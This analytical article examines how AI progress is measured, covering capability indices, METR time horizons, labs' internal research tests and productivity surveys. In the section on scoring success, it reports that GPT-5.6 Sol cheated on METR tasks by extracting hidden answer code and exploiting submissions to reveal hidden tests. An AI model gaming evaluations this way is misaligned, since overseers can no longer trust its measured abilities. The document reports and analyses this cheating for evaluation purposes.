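Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average of nine test scores. The company chooses the weights and publishes them, so anyone can see which tests produced a gain. In the logistic method, nobody chooses the weights, but steep tests on which models score near 50% have the most influence on the result.

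The error in a weighted average is also easy to estimate. For tests with weights *w*, scores *s* and *n* tasks each, the standard error is

√(Σ *w*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

Given the task counts and weights of the nine tests, the error is about 1.7 points if every score is near 50%, and smaller where the company averages several runs. By Wang's rule, the difference between two models on the same tasks has roughly the same error. Gemini 4 Carbon's nine-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon was about five times the error, while Gemini 4 Neon's one-point lead over Carbon was well within it.

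The weighted average requires every model to take every test. It also doesn't correct for ceilings, so a saturated test adds almost the same amount to every top model's total. Artificial Analysis then has to replace the test, which breaks the series. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 64.9. Carbon took first place in October with 59. A chart of the leaders' published scores would make AI appear to have gotten worse between June and October, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in September and again in October.

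Economists face the same problem when they change the goods in a price index, and they join the old series to the new one where the two overlap. The October revision lowered Argon's score by three points, so Carbon's 59 might correspond to about 62 on the earlier scale. But a correction based on one model is unreliable, because a model that is better at the new tests than at the old ones would need a different correction.

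The June score also includes Claude Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 refused. When other testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 ranked considerably lower.

An index like Epoch's can keep old tests, but every new result can change the scores of models that have been out for months. In an Epoch table whose newest models date from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2.0 points. In the September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 led by 0.3. Neither model had become more capable, yet the gap between them shifted by 2.3 points, or about two months of progress. Some of the shift may come from running GPT-5.2 at other settings, and the rest from new tests and results.

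Anthropic's scores may have moved much further. The September card puts the top of the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 at 169.0, while Kaplan's figures from December give 174.6 for its companion model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic most likely refitted the index with harder tests, which stretched the top of the scale. Whatever the cause, scores are safe to compare only within the same fit, so a score from one publication should not be subtracted from a score in another.

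### Does "twice as fast" mean anything?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a proper unit. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as one from 20°C to 30°C, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same amount of improvement as one from 150 to 160. Without such evidence, a claim that progress has doubled in speed has no clear meaning.

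Lewis's argument starts from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a test with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, each step is a gain of about 2 units, so progress is steady. If ability instead rose in proportion to the score, the steps would be 38 points and 10 points, and progress would have slowed to about a quarter of its earlier speed. Both curves fit the data almost equally well. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the *R*² was 0.868, compared with 0.864.

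A different curve changes the results less with dozens of overlapping tests than it does in this example, and Lewis calls the choice of curve a minor issue. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, we can tell from the scores which model is better but not by how much.

The same data can also show linear or exponential progress, depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict METR's time horizons well (*R*² = 0.85). On their conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in ability score is equivalent to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold every year.

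Users' impressions are also inconclusive. On the original index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people thought it was smaller. Ho and colleagues suggested that the later step felt less dramatic because many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable.

Lewis is right that "twice as fast" describes progress on this scale, not in some deeper quantity. This weakens the evidence for the 2024 acceleration, which comes from comparing a slope at scores around 130 with a slope at scores around 150. It matters much less when comparing this month's version with last month's, because neighbouring versions are close together on the scale, and over a short distance almost any reasonable curve relating the scale to that quantity is nearly straight. The error in their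 scores is also in the same units as the gain between them. The order of the models does not depend on the unit.

### One number for uneven abilities

A single ability score only makes sense if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. The fitted abilities explain an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The average rises to 81% on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

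The variation that the general index doesn't explain follows a pattern. Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Burnham, of Epoch AI, which found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

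Differences like these can equal many months of progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit software flaws. On the resulting index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

A model can also improve greatly at one kind of work while barely improving on a general index. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, about a month of progress, but far ahead on a test of whether it could replace the company's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had not trained the model in the broad range of skills that the index measures. If so, the index accurately reflected the model's general ability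 but was a misleading guide to how well it would do the work the company had in mind.

Ho and colleagues accept the objection and suggest statistical models with several dimensions as future work. Indices for separate fields, such as Epoch's for cybersecurity, are a practical alternative, but each uses fewer tests and so has more error. One ability score is enough to rank models released a year apart. But when the expected gain is a single point, a version that improved only at coding could easily look like a general advance or no advance, depending on how many coding tests the index includes.

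### Which tests go in

Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark's average score as one result, however many questions the benchmark has. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would therefore roughly double its weight without adding information about the models. Using results from individual questions would avoid this, but for many benchmarks only the averages are available.

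Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It reports that the slope ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed families of tests in turn, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method. Its index includes the capability tests that its staff regularly track, which avoids picking tests to suit a conclusion. But staff probably track the abilities they are trying to improve, so an index built from those tests will tend to rise faster than one built from tests that other people track.

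Estimates of Mythos Preview's progress differ depending on the index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index shows about six months of progress in 2.2 months, while outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch's index are on trend. These outside estimates are weak evidence because Epoch had not released an official score and they seem to rely on Anthropic's own chart.

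Later data from Epoch point the same way, however. Fable 5, a model of the same class, was half a point above Epoch's trend line in June, while Opus 4.6 had been about two points below it in February. Epoch's line follows the best model from any developer, whereas Anthropic's follows only Anthropic's models, so part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

Lewis raises a similar doubt about the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which those models are strongest. He calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The index may have shifted towards what the new models do well, which would make progress seem to speed up even if overall ability grew at a constant rate. He thinks the time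 horizon could have a similar flaw, in which case the two measures would not be independent evidence.

WeirdML V2, a single test that did not change, shows no acceleration, which fits this account. But Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case the fit already allows for that. Older and easier tests may also look shallow only because most recent models score near their ceilings. Lewis did not refit the index separately on earlier and later benchmarks because he expected the smaller samples to be too noisy to show a change of trend.

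Errors shared by many tests are harder to detect. Suppose a new version has seen some of the answers to every public benchmark in the index, and this raises its scores from 50% to 55%. On tests with a slope of 2, that adds 0.1 units to its estimated ability, or about 2.4 points on Epoch's scale, which is two months of progress. The published interval would not reflect this error, because any random selection of those benchmarks would contain it. An evaluator could check for the error by fitting the index once with public tests and once with private ones, then comparing the new version's lead in each.

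## Measuring by the length of task a model can finish

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It is measured in working time, whereas a capability index has no natural unit. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the New York Times has since compared METR's chart to Moore's law.

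The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's procedure has five steps:

1. Collect tasks. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
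2. Time skilled people on each task. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, discards their failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a task a length of two hours.
3. Run the model six times on each task, after choosing a harness on a smaller, separate set. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating.
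4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is the same logistic function that Epoch's index uses. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model succeeds with probability *p*, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Each model has its own fitted values of *a* and *b*. Suppose a model succeeds in 88% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 73% on one-hour tasks and 27% on 16-hour tasks. The log odds are 2, 1 and −1, and the values of log₂ *t* are −2, 0 and 4. All three points lie on the line with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. On that line, the log odds are zero, meaning a 50% chance of success, at log₂ *t* = 2. The horizon is therefore four hours, although the model never attempted a four-hour task.

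A model that succeeds on half of four-hour tasks can solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeating runs therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

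At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by 21% a month (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21). In the example, the horizon would grow from 4 hours to about 4 hours 50 minutes in a month, but success on four-hour tasks would rise only from 50% to 53.5%. SWE-bench Verified moves about that much in a month at its fastest, so the time horizon is no more sensitive than an ordinary benchmark. It only looks more sensitive because the chart shows hours instead of percentages.

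### The 2025 result and its revisions

METR's first paper covered models released since 2019. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the best model would have reached about two hours by the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

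By then the suite was running short of hard tasks. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length (METR, 2026). It also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

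The trend changed more than the individual estimates did. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the release, put growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from roughly threefold (doubling every 7.5 months) before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is also 3.6 months, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

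In March, METR corrected a mistake in how its fit applied regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). A 20% cut equals slightly more than a month of progress at the current rate. METR warns that the results become more sensitive to choices like this as the suite saturates.

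### Past the end of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, and METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

To convert an interval into months of progress, take the number of doublings between its ends and multiply by the doubling time. For Mythos Preview,

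3.6 × log₂(55/8.5) = 3.6 × 2.7 = 9.7 months

| Model | Estimate | Interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 9.7 |

The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the upper ends of both intervals lie beyond anything METR tested. When a model still passes many of the longest tasks, few results show where its success rate falls below half, so METR has to estimate that point by extending the fitted curve past the data. METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

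Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives another reason for the noise. Long tasks are scarce, and METR more often had to estimate how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, Opus 4.5's 4 hours 50 minutes would have grown to about 7.8 hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was much higher, at 12 hours, which led Cotra to call her own January forecasts much too conservative. But 7.8 hours is well inside the interval around that estimate, so Opus 4.6 may have been exactly on trend.

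### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded with a harder suite. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that software can't score. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. That is only two-thirds of a working week, though Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes this range as about a full one. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

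Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work. Faisal reports that the human times for most of the new tasks are therefore estimates. METR had already used estimates for the 29% of tasks in the old suite that had no usable measurements, basing them on experts' judgment or on the times of people who had checked that the task worked.

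Estimates that are too high for some tasks and too low for others partly cancel out, but a shared bias doesn't. If the estimators overstated every long task by 30%, the best models' horizons would also be 30% too long, which is equivalent to 1.4 months of progress. This wouldn't change the order of two new models tested on the same tasks, but it would make the trend look too steep, because older models' horizons rest on shorter tasks that people were timed completing. A bias of that size would account for about 8% of the doublings in the growth from one hour to 27. METR could check for it by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks.

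The new figures also can't be compared with the old ones, because the tasks changed in between and the April figure was very uncertain. The rise from 16 hours for Mythos Preview in April to 27 in November looks like a sharp slowdown, since at the usual rate 16 hours would have become about 42 by September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. But applying the same five months of growth to the whole uncertainty range for Mythos gives 22 to 144 hours, which includes 27.

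Cotra's forecast shows how much the measured task length depends on the suite. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. By March she thought this was far too low, but the best result on the new suite in November was only slightly above her January median.

### Tasks that are hard to score

Software can check whether a program works, but much research depends on judgement. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR, and its staff rated the designs. None was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

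Models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If there is one grade between those two, the best rating rose two grades in a year, and a typical month would show no change. A finer scale would help only if raters could agree on which grades to give.

There are also few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that they are much harder to study, and especially to quantify, and that he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. But METR can still use them when time is short. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

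### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

The most common criticism of METR's tasks is that they are unlike real jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model scored above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. That result is from METR's original study, when the best model's time horizon was under an hour, so newer models have probably passed 30%.

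METR accepts most of this. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do every eight-hour piece of a professional's job. METR responds that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although their levels differ widely. If that holds, the chart is a poor guide to what models can do at work today but a better guide to how fast they are improving.

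Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the rate as well. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff give to models, Naam calculates that the models complete 80% of real tasks only when the tasks are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

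The gap in level is probably real, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Its size is much less certain, because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and converted their scores on Epoch's capability index into horizons. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no model could satisfy. If a fifth of employees' requests fail because they are ambiguous or need access the model lacks, even a perfect model would score no more than 80% on tasks of any length, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero.

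### Who was timed, and what counts as success

METR times good programmers who have never seen the project. An employee who knows the code would usually be faster, so METR thinks its times are probably too long. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the others give up after six. METR's method gives the task a length of two hours, though a typical professional would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, equivalent to one to two months of progress.

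Critics also object to the 50% success rate, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR publishes both figures and says their trends are very similar. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would need far more tasks, and a few faulty ones could make 99% impossible to reach.

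The 50% success level is still the sensible choice for comparing versions, because success rates change most with ability at that level. The 80% figure is more useful to a customer.

Cheating is a newer problem and affects month-to-month comparisons more directly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR warned that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating runs were detected and counted.

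The choice can change a model's measured horizon by as much as months of progress would. Suppose a model solves 50% of the eight-hour tasks without cheating and passes another 10% by cheating. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the model's success rate is 50% and its horizon is eight hours. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 60% and the log odds rise by 0.41. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier example, the horizon grows by 0.81 doublings, to 14 hours, which is equivalent to almost three months of progress.

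Counting cheating as failure is safer than counting it as success, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating. METR thinks the prompts in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats. Two versions with the same ability could therefore have different measured horizons because one cheated more often, or because reviewers caught more of its cheating.

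### Why the trend is firmer than the order of two models

METR and ErnestScribbler ran separate robustness checks on METR's new results. METR treats each task's human time as exact, so ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts and for the tasks that nobody completed. This widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or more than four months of progress. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

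If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down, but its slope and the order of the models stay the same. The order is uncertain because other errors differ between models. For example, one version may happen to suit the particular long tasks in the suite. These errors mostly average out over many models.

The interval for Mythos Preview is 2.7 doublings wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. Suppose 20 models have independent errors of that size and were released at equal intervals over three years, while the true horizon doubled every 3.6 months. A line fitted to the 20 points would have a slope of 0.28 doublings a month, with a standard error of 0.014. The 95% interval for the doubling time would run from about 3.3 to 4.0 months, which would rule out METR's earlier figure of seven months.

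For two versions released a month apart, the expected gain is the same 0.28 doublings, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1. Even if the newer version is better by a month's progress, the older one will still score higher about 39% of the time. The versions would have to be seven months apart for the expected gain to be twice its standard error.

The seven-month estimate is too pessimistic when both models attempt the same tasks. Anyone can make this paired comparison because METR publishes its raw data and code. But with one run of each model on the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, the difference in success rates still has a standard error of about 9 percentage points by Wang's rule, while a month's progress raises the success rate by about 3.5 points.

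The chart also has gaps because METR doesn't test every release. In spring 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, longer than the six days between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon.

The long-run trend is vulnerable to a different problem, error that varies with task length. To look for it, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. So equal steps on METR's chart are not always equal gains in ability, even though hours are a real unit. Lewis makes a similar objection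 to the capability indices.

The flat stretch no longer affects frontier models, whose horizons are far longer. But there could be another among tasks of 20 or 50 hours, and it would make the horizon rise sharply with little real improvement. Nguyen and Fithian warn that METR's usual checks would not reveal it.

The way METR assigned people to tasks could also distort the trend. If its best programmers did the hardest tasks, they would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low. Progress would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for records of who attempted each task.

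## Tests and records from the laboratories' own research work

METR has to pay people to write and time long tasks, but AI developers already have plenty of them in their records. When engineers fix a training run that went wrong, they leave a record of the logs, the faulty code and the correct explanation. The developer can later give the same logs and code to a model and see whether it finds the fault. These problems are realistic and often hard, their answers have probably never been on the public web, and further research produces new ones.

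Renewing the tasks makes versions harder to compare, though. Suppose a model completes half of the four-hour tasks that researchers give it. The next version has a time horizon 21% longer, so the researchers give it tasks that are 21% longer. Its success rate is still 50%, which hides the improvement. To measure the improvement, the developer has to keep a fixed set of tasks and run every version on them.

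### Replaying old work

OpenAI tests its models on pull requests, the code changes that its staff submit for review. An evaluator restores a project to its state before an employee's change and describes what the change should do. The model edits the files, and hidden tests check the result. By late 2025, OpenAI's best models passed about half of these tasks.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is a harder test, with 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model receives the code and records from the time and has to explain, for example, why a training run was producing strange results. GPT-5 scored 2% in August 2025. Each problem is worth five percentage points, and at scores near 50%, running each version once could reliably detect only gains of about 31 points or more. The test therefore can't track progress from month to month, though it can show that models have begun to solve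 such problems.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 cover more routine work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

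A success rate of 46% on those tasks suggests a time horizon of two to three hours for OpenAI's own research, about a tenth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's tasks. Part of the gap probably exists because some of OpenAI's tasks depend on things only its staff know.

Because success varies so widely by type of work, any overall success rate is also easy to misread. If half the jobs were training-run checks and half were inference code, the agents would succeed at 52% of them. If staff then learned what the agents were good at and made 80% of the jobs training-run checks, the rate would rise to 68% without any change in the model.

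### Speeding up training code

Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The score is the speed-up, which isn't capped at 100 as a percentage score is. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a score of about 3 in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 16.5 that November, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 in April 2026. The score grew by about 30% a month over that period.

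The speed-up isn't capped at 100%, but the hardware limits how fast the program can run, and nobody knows how close a 52-fold speed-up is to that limit. The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. Its engineers have already optimised the code they use for Claude, and if a step takes a tenth of a training run, even an unlimited speed-up of that step would shorten the run by only a tenth.

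Anthropic also used fixed pass marks on these tests to rule out dangerous levels of ability, but models have since exceeded them. In one system card, the company described all of its AI research tests as close to saturation, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan.

Google has tested its models on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a strong expert solution. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, reports an average of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. On one problem, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the expert's solution. Scores above 1 mean that the model beats the reference solutions, but with so few problems, one unusually good result can noticeably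 raise the average. The problems also come from METR rather than Google's own research, so they don't measure how well Gemini works with Google's code.

### Standing in for a researcher

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 includes results on a more ambitious test, which Mowshowitz describes as a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that the report calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores are not the share of Anthropic's researchers that each model could replace.

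Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview but scored 4.5 points lower. By Wang's rule, Anthropic would need nearly 1,000 independent tasks to detect a difference of that size reliably with one run of each model, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Detecting Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 would take only about 125 tasks. But Mythos 5 may have done badly, so Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview is the safer figure. The report covers models up to 15 July, so that lead amounts to a gain of about two and a half points a month.

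Anthropic describes a smaller improvement than the score suggests. It calls Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and sees no jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Its general index put Model 2 only about a month ahead, so the research test was the only one of the three to show a large improvement.

Outsiders can't run the test to check which description is right. Anthropic's previous report, from February, had the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that it relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the company's research test suites, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

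### How much of the research AI does

Developers can also record what AI contributes to their actual work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of three measurements: how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development.

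Any such share depends on how the company divides up the work. Suppose a team finishes ten jobs in a week. Claude leads six that would each have taken a person one hour, and people lead four that take ten hours each. Claude leads 60% of the jobs but only 13% of the work by time. The share can also rise because AI makes new work worthwhile. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not otherwise have happened. Much of it was optional, such as extra data dashboards. If Claude leads many such jobs, its share rises even though it has replaced no human work.

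Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. If that means leading more than half of the research, the share Claude leads has to rise by about two and a half percentage points a month. A slightly looser definition of "leads" could easily produce a change that large, so the monthly figures will be useful only if Anthropic keeps its definition fixed and has people check a sample of the classifications.

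OpenAI measures how much work it hands over to its agents, which do 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace. If the figure counts the time agents spend running, an agent that takes longer to do the same job will raise it. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built a "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

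### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before. It also warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code may be longer than necessary or less valuable, and researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

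METR (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much a researcher's total output would grow if they produced eight times as much code. In the simplest model, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher who used to spend a fraction β of their time coding and now produces *M* times as much code has a total output *M*^β times as large. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8. In all the economic models METR tried, total output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

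More output from researchers does not speed up research by the same factor, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and computing stays the same, methods improve 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

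Better methods are only one reason models become more capable, since companies also use more computation for training each year. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. This implies that better methods used to provide between half and two-thirds of the growth in capabilities. On those assumptions, if methods improve 1.8 times as fast, capabilities advance about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast.

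| What speeds up | Factor | If half the new code is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | 4 |
| Researchers' total output | 2.8 | 2 |
| Improvement in methods | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Growth in capabilities | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

The exact numbers depend on rough assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. But every step makes the factor smaller, so a large figure for code is compatible with a modest change in how fast models improve.

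### What staff report and what a stopwatch shows

Staff estimates of how much AI increases their productivity have risen steeply. According to the thread that wunan quotes, heavy users of Claude at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x. In spring 2026, the reported gain from Mythos Preview was 4x. Cotra writes that by the autumn, informal reports put the gain from Anthropic's internal models at about 12x.

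Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the spring figure can't mean researchers worked four times as fast in the sense that matters for progress. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos helped about as much as making every researcher 1.55 times as fast at everything they do. Staff may be counting extra work of little value, or thinking mainly of tasks that AI does well.

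METR (2026) also concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people estimate such effects poorly.

In that earlier research, a controlled trial in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI had taken 19% longer.

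The trial used AI tools from early 2025 and projects that the developers knew unusually well, so it is weak evidence of how today's models affect work at Anthropic. Its finding that developers misjudge their own speed is more likely to last. They thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. They recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is growth of about 3.7% a month, so an error as large as the developers' would equal about eleven months of growth.

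If people exaggerate by the same factor every time, the trend is still accurate, but nobody has shown that they do. The respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, compared with a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, so a small change in wording could look like a year of progress. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

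METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered.

Developers who did take part could still leave out the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the second kind, the trial will show no benefit. Timing tasks has also become harder. A developer who sets three agents to work and then answers email may spend three hours on three tasks at once, and there is no obvious way to measure how long each took.

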